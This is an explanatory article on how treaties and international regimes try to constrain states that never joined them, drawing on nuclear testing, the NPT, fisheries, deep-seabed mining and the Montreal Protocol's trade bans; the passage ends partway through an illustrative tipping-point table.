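# Enforcing global risk regimes against states that never joined them

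## Why a treaty does not bind a state that stays out

Global risk regimes are the treaties, and the bodies, rules and practices that apply them, that states use to try to contain dangers that cross borders. Existing regimes deal with radioactive fallout, ozone depletion and the spread of nuclear weapons, and recent proposals would add one for artificial intelligence more capable than people. Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. A state that never agrees, known as a hold-out or non-party, may continue an activity the others have given up, and the harm may still reach them. Member states have responded with offers of money, trade bans and appeals to the United Nations Security Council, but how far they may go has long been disputed.

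Nuclear testing in the atmosphere is an example of this problem. In August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. By the time the United Nations published *Cessation of Nuclear-Weapon Tests*, some 110 states had joined, but China and France had not. On 26 September 1976 China exploded a nuclear device above ground at its Lop Nor site, with a force equal to 20,000 to 200,000 tons of TNT.

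Strong, Smith and Johnson (1977) tracked the debris for the US Environmental Protection Agency in *EPA Assessment of Fallout in the United States from Atmospheric Nuclear Testing*. High-altitude winds carried it across the Pacific within days. American instruments had barely detected fallout from earlier Chinese tests, because such debris usually stays high and sinks over months or years. This time a storm system pulled it down from about 30,000 feet to the height where rain was forming over the eastern states. The rain left radioactive iodine on pasture, cows ate the grass, and the iodine passed into their milk and then to the thyroid glands of people who drank it. Pennsylvania told residents to wash garden vegetables and warned that milk might be dangerously radioactive. According to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, a federal agency then announced that there was no serious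 risk.

The agency's scientists put the total dose to American thyroids at 68,000 man-rads (a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed). At their best estimate of the risk, they expected 4.3 extra thyroid cancers over 45 years, far too few to detect among some 380,000 from all other causes. The people exposed lived under a government that had given up such tests thirteen years before, but the test-ban treaty gave that government no claim against China.

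### The rule of consent

Lawyers call the rule that shielded China *pacta tertiis*, after a Roman maxim that agreements neither burden nor benefit outsiders. Its modern wording is in Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that codifies how treaties work. Under Article 34, a treaty cannot impose duties on a "third State" or give it rights without that state's consent. A "third State" is any state that is not a party to the treaty.

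The next three articles explain what consent means, with different rules for obligations and rights. Under Article 35, an obligation binds an outsider only if the parties intended the provision to create one and the outsider expressly accepts it in writing. A right also needs the outsider's assent, but under Article 36 the law presumes that assent until there is some sign to the contrary. Under Article 37, once an outsider has accepted an obligation, the parties normally cannot change or revoke it without the outsider's agreement, and they cannot revoke a right they meant to be irrevocable.

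The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted these articles, explained in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that when an outsider accepts an obligation, it in effect makes a second agreement alongside the treaty, and this second agreement binds it. The standard example is Switzerland's dealings with France after the First World War. Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles concerned the old customs-free zones along the Franco-Swiss border. Switzerland was not a party to the treaty, but in May 1919 it sent France a note saying it could acquiesce in the article on certain conditions, one being that it was not agreeing to abolish the zones. France later argued that the article had ended the treaties underlying the zones. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument and held that the article bound Switzerland only as far as its note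 had accepted it.

A treaty can more easily give rights to a state outside it than impose obligations on that state, because nobody can force a right on a state that does not want it. The usual example is a treaty that opens a canal or a strait to the ships of all nations. The Commission's members disagreed about whether such a treaty creates the right at once or merely offers it, but concluded that the difference would seldom matter in practice. They agreed about obligations, but treated separately the case of an aggressor state on which others impose terms in conformity with the UN Charter.

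The rule rests on the principle of sovereign equality, under which no state has authority over another. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, argued that states would openly contradict this principle if they could write rules for others by signing a treaty among themselves. During the drafting, according to Rozakis in *Treaties and Third States*, newly independent and socialist countries wanted the strictest possible form of consent, while many Western jurists were readier to see general rules bind a state that had never individually agreed to them. The newer states largely won, so while the Commission's draft required only that an outsider "expressly" accept an obligation, the conference that finished the Convention added that it must do so in writing. The drafters made no exception for treaties such as those setting up international waterways, which some writers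 had argued bind everyone because of their subject. They did leave open the route of customary law, which binds states generally because they follow a practice and accept it as law.

The requirement of consent also protects a treaty's members. Schweisfurth distinguished an outsider's legal rights from its interests, and held that if a treaty damages only its interests, the outsider can resist politically but not legally. His examples were military alliances and trade agreements that favour their own members. The Soviet Union could lobby Turkey against joining the North Atlantic Treaty in 1951, but it had no legal ground for preventing Turkey from joining. By the same reasoning, states that agree to trade less with a state that stays out do not violate its legal rights unless they have promised it that trade.

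A state can also consent to an obligation without joining a treaty. In 1973 Australia took France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, and that June the court called on France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, when its officials announced that it would stop. The court held in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974) that these public statements legally bound France, and it ended the case without deciding whether the tests had been unlawful. China held its last atmospheric test in October 1980, according to *China Conducts Atmospheric Nuclear Test* (Benton, 2023), and Premier Zhao Ziyang publicly pledged in March 1986 that there would be no more.

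### Hold-outs, leavers and violators

Arguments about enforcement tend to confuse three sorts of state, and there is an example of each under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. India is a hold-out. It never joined the NPT, so its nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 did not breach it. A state is a hold-out only in relation to a particular treaty, and India is a party to the 1963 test ban.

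North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had suspended an earlier notice in 1993, one day before that notice was due to take effect. The other parties have never settled whether it is still a member. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from a treaty as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, a state normally has no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it. Where such a right exists, the state must give a year's notice. A state that withdraws still has any duty it would owe under general international law without the treaty.

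Iran violated its obligations while a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it joined in 1970. In 2005 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, under which inspectors check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. A serious breach has legal consequences that staying out does not. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties may, by unanimous agreement, suspend the treaty in their relations with the violator. If one state's breach radically changes the position of every other party, as it may in a disarmament treaty, any of them may suspend its own performance. The violator has also wronged the states to which it made the promise, which can justify stronger measures.

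### What a hold-out does to the others

A hold-out can trouble the members of a regime in two ways. It may be a free rider, which enjoys a global public good that others make sacrifices to provide and from which no country can be excluded, such as an intact ozone layer. Or it may be a risk imposer, whose own activity exposes others to serious harm, as China's did in 1976. A pure free rider is unfair to the others, but it leaves them no worse off than if it did not exist. A risk imposer does make them worse off, and they could object even if they had made no sacrifices themselves. Many hold-outs are both. A country that burns coal freely while its neighbours cut back benefits from their effort and adds to their warming.

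How much one hold-out matters depends on how states' efforts combine. For some goods, the outcome depends on the sum of all contributions. Suppose every state but one halves its carbon emissions. If the hold-out produces 1 per cent of the world's emissions, the total still falls by 49.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under full participation. If it produces 30 per cent, the total falls by only 35 per cent. A hold-out is a serious loss only if it is large, and even then the other states' cuts still reduce the total.

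Fallout also accumulates. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, 528 took place in the atmosphere, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The 1963 treaty ended most atmospheric testing. Strong and colleagues counted 18 Chinese tests since October 1964. Test counts are a rough guide to fallout because bombs differ enormously in size, but the ban was clearly worth having even though China and France stayed out.

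Other goods depend on the weakest link, meaning the lowest single contribution determines the result for everyone. Eradicating a disease is the clearest case. When the campaign against smallpox began, the disease was killing more than a million people a year, almost all in poor countries. Rich countries also stood to gain, as Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* explains, because they could stop using a vaccine that was costly and had its own risks. But they could stop only if every country eliminated the disease. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. Had the virus kept circulating there, every other country would have had to keep vaccinating, however thorough its own campaign.

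The two kinds of good also give a state different reasons for staying out. Where contributions add up, a state can save its money and still get most of the benefit. Where the outcome depends on whichever state does least, a state that stays out destroys the benefit for itself as well as others, so it has much less temptation to free-ride, and the more likely obstacle is that it cannot do its part. Several countries lacked the means to eliminate smallpox on their own, so they needed help from abroad, and threats would have done little. The campaign nearly failed for lack of money, even though its benefits came to more than 400 times its cost.

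### The ladder of pressure

The means that states can use on a hold-out form a rough ladder, and the law asks for more justification at each step.

Persuasion and payment are the mildest ways to bring in a state that has stayed out, and they require no legal ground. Members may lawfully offer its government aid, technology or easier terms in return for a signature. Under the Vienna Convention, however, a state may treat its consent as invalid if another negotiating state corrupted its representative, and a treaty is void if anyone procured it by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter.

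The next step is retorsion, which is conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation of the state that engages in it. The International Law Commission (2001), in its commentary on the responsibility of states, gave as examples restrictions on diplomatic contacts, embargoes of various kinds and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. A state can use retorsion even if the target has done nothing wrong, but its own commitments limit what it can do. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that the trade embargo the United States had declared against Nicaragua the year before breached a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. Without such a treaty, the same embargo could have counted as retorsion. Trade agreements now cover so much of the world's commerce that they greatly restrict the use of trade measures to press a state that stays out of a regime.

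Countermeasures involve breaking an obligation to the target state, for instance by freezing assets that a treaty protects. They are lawful only in response to an earlier wrongful act by that state, and only to make it stop and repair the damage. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its measures must be proportionate, involve no force, and be reversible as far as possible. If the target did nothing wrongful, the state taking the measures is responsible for its own breach. The International Law Commission left unsettled whether states that have suffered no injury may take countermeasures on behalf of others, calling the practice "embryonic". This uncertainty matters for risks whose harm is spread thinly across the world.

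A state that stays out of a treaty has not broken it, so other states cannot justify countermeasures by its absence alone. They can respond to that absence only with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. In 1976 the United States could have reduced its contacts with China over the fallout from a Chinese nuclear test, but to break an existing obligation to China in response, it would have needed to show that the test violated some rule other than the test ban.

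Sanctions by the Security Council do not depend on a breach of treaty. The Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and it needs nine of its fifteen votes with no veto from a permanent member. Its decisions then bind UN members because they accepted that power when they joined, so even here the obligation goes back to consent, at least for members. (Article 2(6) of the Charter raises the question of non-members.)

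Force is the most severe way to enforce a regime. The UN Charter forbids it except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Refusing to sign a treaty is not an armed attack, and it does not remove the need for authorisation. The best-known strikes on nuclear reactors are not precedents for using force against a state that stays out of a treaty. Israel, which was not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and both of those states were parties.

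## How rules can reach a state without its signature

A treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it, but the same rule may bind that state as customary law, which applies to states generally. Some lawyers also hold that certain treaties settle a matter for the whole world. Members of a regime can also reach outsiders through the powers they already have over territory, ports and resources that outsiders need.

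### Customary law

Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule may come to bind a state outside the treaty as custom. The International Court of Justice set the test for this in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, which puts every point of the boundary equally far from the nearest coasts. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf prescribed this method for neighbours who could not agree, unless special circumstances justified another line. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. Because its coast curves inward, the lines drawn from either side would have met in front of it and left it a small wedge of seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance had become custom and bound West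 Germany anyway.

The court held that a treaty rule can become custom, even within a few years, if it meets several conditions. The rule must be one that could serve as a general rule of law. Participation in the treaty must be widespread and representative, and must include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. States must also follow the rule extensively and almost uniformly, in the belief that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The equidistance rule did not meet these conditions. Parties could opt out of the article containing it by making a reservation, which suggested that they did not regard it as a general rule. The number of ratifications was respectable but too small. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries, but more than half of the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they were probably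 just applying the convention.

Richard Baxter, an American international lawyer, pointed out in 1970 that this reasoning creates a paradox. As more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently. This is a serious problem for a regime that nearly every state has joined. Most of the few states outside the NPT have built nuclear weapons, and their practice is evidence against a customary ban. Some Soviet writers held that the NPT and the 1963 test ban bound everyone, because peace depended on them and a single outsider could defeat their purpose. Schweisfurth replied that these were good reasons to want every state to join, but that they could not explain how a state came to owe a duty it had never accepted.

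He also thought that a customary rule binds only the states that have individually recognised it. The court took a looser approach in 1969, under which general acceptance, including acceptance by the specially affected states, would be enough. Most lawyers follow the court but make an exception for the persistent objector, a state that openly rejects a rule while it is forming and keeps rejecting it. In a 1951 judgment on fishing grounds, the court observed that a ten-mile limit on the width of bays could not apply to Norway in any case, because Norway had always opposed applying it to the Norwegian coast.

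The persistent objector exception has limits. A state that stays silent while a rule forms cannot object later, and no objection releases a state from a peremptory norm such as the ban on genocide. The American scholar Jonathan Charney doubted that the exception had much support in practice. If it holds, custom can bind a state that paid no attention to a new rule, but a state can escape the rule by objecting early and repeatedly.

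### The duty not to harm other states

Some customary rules are older than the treaties on the same subject. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal ruled on a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes were damaging farms and forests in the US state of Washington. It held that no state may let its territory be used to cause such injury in another, if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The United States could have invoked this duty against China after the 1976 fallout, but it would have had trouble proving injury, since the expected cancers were too few to detect.

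In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. The judges held that states must prevent significant harm to the climate system, even though the harm comes from the sum of all emissions and nobody can trace a particular injury to one country. The standard is due diligence, which concerns a state's effort rather than its results. It is stricter when the harm is more likely and more serious, and for states with greater means. It applies before any harm has happened, and scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay.

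The court also found a customary duty to co-operate. States need not conclude treaties, but they must make good-faith efforts to arrive at some form of collective action. A state that complies with the climate treaties fully and in good faith can point to that as a sign that it substantially meets its customary duties. A non-party that co-operates with the parties in an equivalent way may, in certain instances, be treated the same. A non-party that does not co-operate "has the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet its customary obligations.

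A state may still stay out of the Paris Agreement, but it must then justify its conduct without relying on the treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) connected the finding with the United States' withdrawal from the agreement, since a state that leaves keeps its duties under customary international law.

The opinion has weaknesses as a means of enforcement. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) explains that it is not binding, although it carries weight as an authoritative reading of the law. To get a binding judgment, the state bringing the case must show that both sides have accepted the court's jurisdiction, which again requires consent. The duty is also general, with no figure for any country's emissions and no right of entry for inspectors. Custom is poorly suited to rules as detailed as those in a modern treaty, as Franckx argued about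 fishing in *Pacta Tertiis and the Agreement*.

### Objective regimes

A more ambitious theory is that some treaties bind outsiders directly, because the parties have settled the status of a place or an institution for the whole world. Lawyers call these objective regimes. In 1964 Humphrey Waldock, who was drafting rules on the law of treaties for the International Law Commission, proposed a test for these regimes, which the Commission later dropped. The parties had to intend to create general rights and duties in the general interest, for example over a waterway or a region, and they had to include the states with authority over the territory. An outsider that did not protest within a set number of years would count as having consented.

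The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 comes closest to applying to states that never joined. Twelve states agreed to keep the continent peaceful, ban nuclear explosions there and set aside their territorial disputes. Under Article X, each party undertakes to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to see that "no one" acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles. This plainly covers outsiders, but it puts the duty on the parties. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie, whom Franckx cites, thought the article could be read as an admission that the treaty itself does not bind non-parties. Malaysia began attacking the treaty at the United Nations in 1982 as the work of an exclusive club, but joined it in 2011.

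Little case law supports the idea that a treaty can affect states that never joined it. In 1920 a commission of jurists held that Sweden could insist on the demilitarisation of the Åland Islands, although it was not a party to the 1856 agreement that had imposed it. The Swiss scholar Philippe Cahier found only this case and that of Namibia in which anyone had relied on the idea, and he thought both had simpler explanations. Schweisfurth agreed, arguing that where the whole world respects such a regime, outsiders have accepted it as custom, recognised it, or acquiesced in it for so long that they can no longer object. The chapter *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* argues, by contrast, that the treaty can affect outsiders even where its rules are not custom, because they no longer have absolute freedom in the matter, though they never become parties. The two accounts differ mainly over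 a state that has protested from the beginning; Schweisfurth's view is that the regime does not bind such a state.

Supporters of objective regimes also cite a 1949 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. In September 1948 a militant group in Jerusalem had assassinated Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, and the United Nations wanted to claim compensation from Israel, which was not yet a member. The Court advised that the UN could do so. It reasoned that fifty states, the great majority of the international community at the time, had been able to create a body with "objective international personality", which existed in law for non-members too. Israel became a member a month later and paid in 1950.

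Schweisfurth found the reasoning weak. The court's only argument was the number of founding states, and if states need not recognise one another, they should hardly have to recognise an organisation that other states set up. The opinion was also narrower than its admirers suggest. It let the United Nations bring a claim, but the duty to make amends for the killing came from general international law, and the court did not hold that the Charter's other obligations applied to Israel.

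Article 2(6) of the UN Charter appears to go further. It requires the organisation to ensure that non-member states follow the Charter's principles as far as peace and security require. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen read this as a claim to bind non-members, while Schweisfurth read it as a duty of the organisation alone. The question arose in practice in 1966, when the Security Council imposed sanctions on Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. The Council urged non-members to observe the sanctions, citing Article 2(6). Switzerland, then a non-member, replied that they did not legally bind it, but it kept its trade with Rhodesia from rising above the usual level. The dispute now matters much less because almost every state is a UN member.

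### Control of a place or a resource

Treaty members can regulate their own conduct in ways that affect non-members without binding them. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, each member had to limit the coffee it bought from non-members whenever export quotas were in effect. Non-members had no duty to export less, as Schweisfurth noted, but they could expect to sell less.

High-seas fishing shows how far this approach can go. Normally only a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, may police it on the high seas, so a few boats registered in an outside state can deplete a fishery that others have agreed to protect. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, in force since 2001, covers stocks that straddle the edge of coastal waters or migrate over long distances. Regional organisations set the catch limits. Under Article 8, only states that belong to the organisation,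 or agree to apply its rules, may fish the stocks it regulates. Under Article 17, a state that does neither must not authorise its ships to fish there. Article 21 lets inspectors from a member of the organisation board the vessels of other parties to the Agreement, even parties that have not joined the organisation.

Writers disagreed about how the agreement affected states that had not joined it. The Spanish diplomat José de Yturriaga complained that its provisions on boarding and inspection seemed to ignore the rule of consent, while Elizabeth deLone welcomed Article 8 as an end to free riding. Franckx concluded that both had misread the agreement. He argued that the right to board covers only vessels of "another State Party", and that Article 8, though it refers to "States", departs so far from the old freedom to fish that it can bind only those that accepted it. He found support in the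 dispute over southern bluefin tuna that Australia and New Zealand brought against Japan in 1999. The judges noted that outsiders' catches had grown considerably, but told the three countries only to seek agreement with them. None of the judges suggested that the three could exclude the outsiders.

The agreement therefore binds a state that accepts it but stays out of a regional organisation, while a state that rejects both keeps its freedom to fish. Members can still make that freedom less useful. A state is sovereign over its ports, so it may inspect a foreign boat before letting it land its catch, or refuse the landing altogether. Franckx accepted this as lawful, provided the state does not discriminate among foreign ships. Such measures have little effect on a boat that can sell its fish at home or in another outsider's port. Some fisheries bodies have also banned tuna imports from particular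 countries.

The International Criminal Court relies on its members' control of their territory. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets it try people of any nationality for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide committed on the territory of a party. The United States, which has not joined, objects. David Scheffer, who led the US delegation at the 1998 negotiations, argued that a treaty cannot put a non-party's nationals before a court their government never accepted. His main concern was soldiers sent abroad on official missions, because trying them would in effect judge their government's policy.

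Defenders of the International Criminal Court reply that the Rome Statute imposes no duty on the United States. They argue that a country may try any foreigner for a crime on its own soil, so it may hand that power to a court it shares with others. This seems right for an ordinary soldier. It is less convincing for a serving head of state, whom foreign national courts normally may not try, because a government cannot hand over a power it does not have.

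In 2018, judges at the International Criminal Court held that it could consider the deportation of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, from Myanmar. Myanmar is not a party to the court's treaty, but the victims had fled across the border into Bangladesh, which is. Borrowing the International Court of Justice's 1949 reasoning about the United Nations, the judges also held that more than 120 states had created a court with objective personality, meaning a legal existence that does not depend on recognition by non-members.

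In practice the court has much less power over non-parties, which generally have no duty to arrest anyone for it. The United States persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to hand over Americans, and it imposed sanctions on court officials in 2020 and again in 2025. When the parties added the crime of aggression to the court's powers, they exempted the nationals of non-parties unless the Security Council refers the case.

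### Mining the deep seabed

All of these arguments now bear on a dispute over mining the Pacific seabed. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind, and nobody may mine it except through the International Seabed Authority, which the convention created. The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 US law allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license companies to explore and mine there, and the agency granted some exploration licences in 1984. In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing, and within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary.

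Most of the mining interest is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, where lumps of metal-rich rock lie on the seabed. In October 2026, The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reported that companies had obtained or requested US rights to an area about half the size of the one the Authority had designated for mining in the zone. Some of the claims overlapped with areas that the Authority had already contracted out or was holding in reserve, partly for developing countries.

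The United States holds that deep seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that the convention's seabed rules bind only its parties. President Reagan rejected those rules in the early 1980s, which gives the United States some claim to be a persistent objector. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, answered in 2025 that the ban on mining outside the convention binds all states, including those that never ratified it. China's foreign ministry also called the American move a violation of international law.

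The case for a customary ban is fairly strong. The Authority has 172 members. In 1970 the United States voted for a General Assembly declaration that the deep seabed was the common heritage of mankind, and no state voted against it. In the 1980s Britain, France, Japan and several others had their own mining laws, but they later joined the convention. No other country is known to accept mining applications for international waters on its own. The United States has also been inconsistent in its objection. In 1994 it signed an agreement revising the seabed rules, and it took part in the Authority provisionally until 1998.

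The United States never ratified the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea or the 1994 agreement on its seabed mining rules, and it never repealed its own 1980 law on seabed mining. Because it is able to mine the deep seabed, it is one of the states whose practice matters most under the International Court of Justice's 1969 test for customary law. Custom probably supports the principle that no state may own the deep seabed, which the American law accepts. It is less clear that custom also gives the International Seabed Authority the sole right to issue mining licences.

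Parties to the convention have some control over the companies involved. Nauru and Tonga, for example, sponsored the exploration contracts that subsidiaries of The Metals Company signed with the Authority. In July 2025 the Authority's Council asked its legal and technical commission to look into possible breaches by contractors. Parties must also refuse to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the convention, which could make those minerals hard to sell or process in their territory.

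Disagreements among the members have weakened their response. When the Council met in July 2026, it put off the mining rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The full membership then ended its annual meeting without agreeing on the rules, as wallstreetONLINE's *Staaten einigen sich nicht auf Regeln* (2026) reported. More than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters for now, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Without agreed rules, the Authority has little to offer a company choosing between its permit and an American one.

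American officials have continued to advance seabed mining applications. In June 2026 a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., announced that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance", according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026). The agency later certified The Metals Company's exploration application, and on 30 September two conservation groups sued. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) describes their complaint, which relies on the 1980 law and concerns documents that NOAA withheld from the public. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that on 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its licence and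 mining permit by mid-December. No one has yet begun commercial mining of the deep seabed.

### Whether the consent rule can cope

The American law professor Andrew Guzman argued in *Against Consent* (2012) that international lawyers value consent too highly. If every state can refuse, a new rule can bind them all only if each expects to gain from it. Suppose a rule would be worth 10 units to each of 190 countries and leave one other country 50 units worse off. The world would gain 1,850 units, but that country would refuse. The others could pay it to agree, but such deals are hard to reach among many governments, and the prospect of payment gives others a reason to hold out too. Guzman would keep consent, but he wanted lawyers to give more weight to custom, and to the decisions of international organisations and tribunals, when a large common problem calls for it. His objection is most serious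 where one refusal ruins the result for everyone. Where each country's effort adds to the total, the other 190 can go ahead and lose only the hold-out's contribution.

Nico Krisch asked in *The Decay of Consent* (2014) whether the demand for global public goods had already changed the law. He found that formal treaty-making had changed less than critics of consent had hoped. Instead, decisions had moved to the Security Council, to informal groups of regulators and rich countries, and to powerful states that acted alone and expected others to follow. As a result, outsiders had lost some of the protection that consent gave them without gaining a vote.

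Defenders of consent had long feared something similar. In 1983 the French jurist Prosper Weil warned that a few states could end up making law for the rest in the name of the international community. Franckx credited consent with the rather high rate at which states comply with international law, and they might comply less with rules that others had made for them.

The seabed dispute complicates the defence, because there the consent rule protects one of the most powerful states in the world against almost all the others. Weakening the rule would not necessarily end that protection, since other governments would still have to enforce the ban on the United States, and they would find it much easier to enforce such rules on a small country. Critics can answer that consent should also count for the people who bear the risk, such as the Americans exposed to the fallout of 1976, whom nobody asked.

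## The Montreal Protocol's trade bans on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, put pressure on non-members without claiming to bind them. Its parties agreed to stop some of their trade with any state outside the treaty. Every country eventually joined, but it is hard to tell how much the trade bans contributed, because the parties also offered poorer countries money and extra time to comply.

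### What the Protocol controls

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy this ozone. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. They are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage whichever country it comes from.

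The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* came into force in January 1989. It first covered five CFCs and three halons, which are chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) sets out the original terms. Parties had to cut their production and consumption of CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, and freeze halons. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years. The parties later added more chemicals and brought the deadlines forward, so that rich countries had to give up CFCs almost entirely by the end of 1995.

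### Article 4, from chemicals to finished goods

The rules on outsiders are in Article 4. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, publishes the original wording in *Article 4*. Each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from any non-party within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, so from January 1990 a CFC producer outside the treaty could no longer sell to customers inside it.

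Restrictions on exports followed in January 1993, when developing countries in the treaty could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties. Rich parties still could, but those sales now counted towards their own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. Amendments soon replaced this arrangement with an export ban for all parties.

A ban on the chemicals alone would have let non-parties go on shipping CFCs inside refrigerators, because the Protocol's definition of a "controlled substance" excludes CFCs in finished products. Article 4 therefore required the parties to list products that contained the chemicals. Their list covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and some ingredients of plastic foam. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to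 it had a year to ban those imports from non-parties. The European Community wrote the ban into its law, with a list of customs codes to guide officials.

The most ambitious part of Article 4 concerned goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The parties gave themselves five years to decide whether they could restrict such imports from non-parties. In 1993 their expert panel advised against it. Some goods held traces that laboratories could find only at great expense, and a circuit board cleaned with CFCs might hold none. The parties accepted this advice in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, calling such a ban "not feasible" at that stage and asking the panel to keep the question under review.

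Article 4 also required parties to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and forbade parties to give new subsidies, credits or insurance for such exports. Equipment for recycling or replacing the chemicals was exempt.

Later amendments extended the bans to more chemicals. Under paragraph 9 of the Ozone Secretariat's current text of *Article 4*, a state that joined the Protocol but has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical, even if it counts as a party for others, such as CFCs.

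### The exemption for a non-party that complies

Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that the state fully complies with the controls and with the article itself, and if the state has submitted data to prove this. The exemption originally covered only imports from such a state, but a later amendment extended it to exports.

The exemption for non-parties that make the same cuts as the parties matters for legitimacy, because it ties the bans to what a state does to the ozone layer. Without it, the parties would be punishing states for exercising their right not to sign. A government that objects to the treaty's institutions, or to treaties in general, can stay out and lose no trade if it makes the cuts.

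The parties decide whether a non-party qualifies for the exemption, and the non-party has no vote. It must also restrict its own trade with other non-parties, since compliance with Article 4 is one of the conditions. The paragraph refers to the main control schedule in Article 2, not the ten-year delay for developing countries in Article 5, which applies only to parties. On this wording, a poor country would have to cut as fast as a rich one to earn the exemption, although it could cut much later if it joined.

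### Two aims

Negotiators later gave two reasons for the bans, which were to draw states into the protocol and to stop the industry from moving out. Without the bans, a company could have built a CFC plant in a non-party and shipped its output back to its old customers. Some negotiators remembered wider membership as the main purpose, while others thought it was a side effect of measures against industrial migration.

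The bans aim to draw states into the treaty and to stop production from moving outside it. These aims overlap, since industry has nowhere to go once every country has joined. But the second can justify a ban that persuades no state to join, because closing markets to a hold-out's CFCs keeps imports from undoing the parties' own cuts. The OECD found very few documented cases of plants moving to escape the controls. Smuggling was a greater problem, at an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, but it depended largely on legal production and stocks in countries that had joined.

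### A tipping game

The economist Scott Barrett argued that trade restrictions of this kind can create a tipping point in membership. An invented example illustrates his argument. Suppose there are 100 identical states, and the cuts cost each member 10 units. Members do not trade with outsiders, and each state loses half a unit for every trading partner it loses. If *k* states are members, an outsider loses *k*/2. A member loses trade with 100 − *k* outsiders, which costs it 50 − *k*/2, in addition to the 10 for its cuts.

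| Members (*k*) | Outsider's loss | Member's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 10 |

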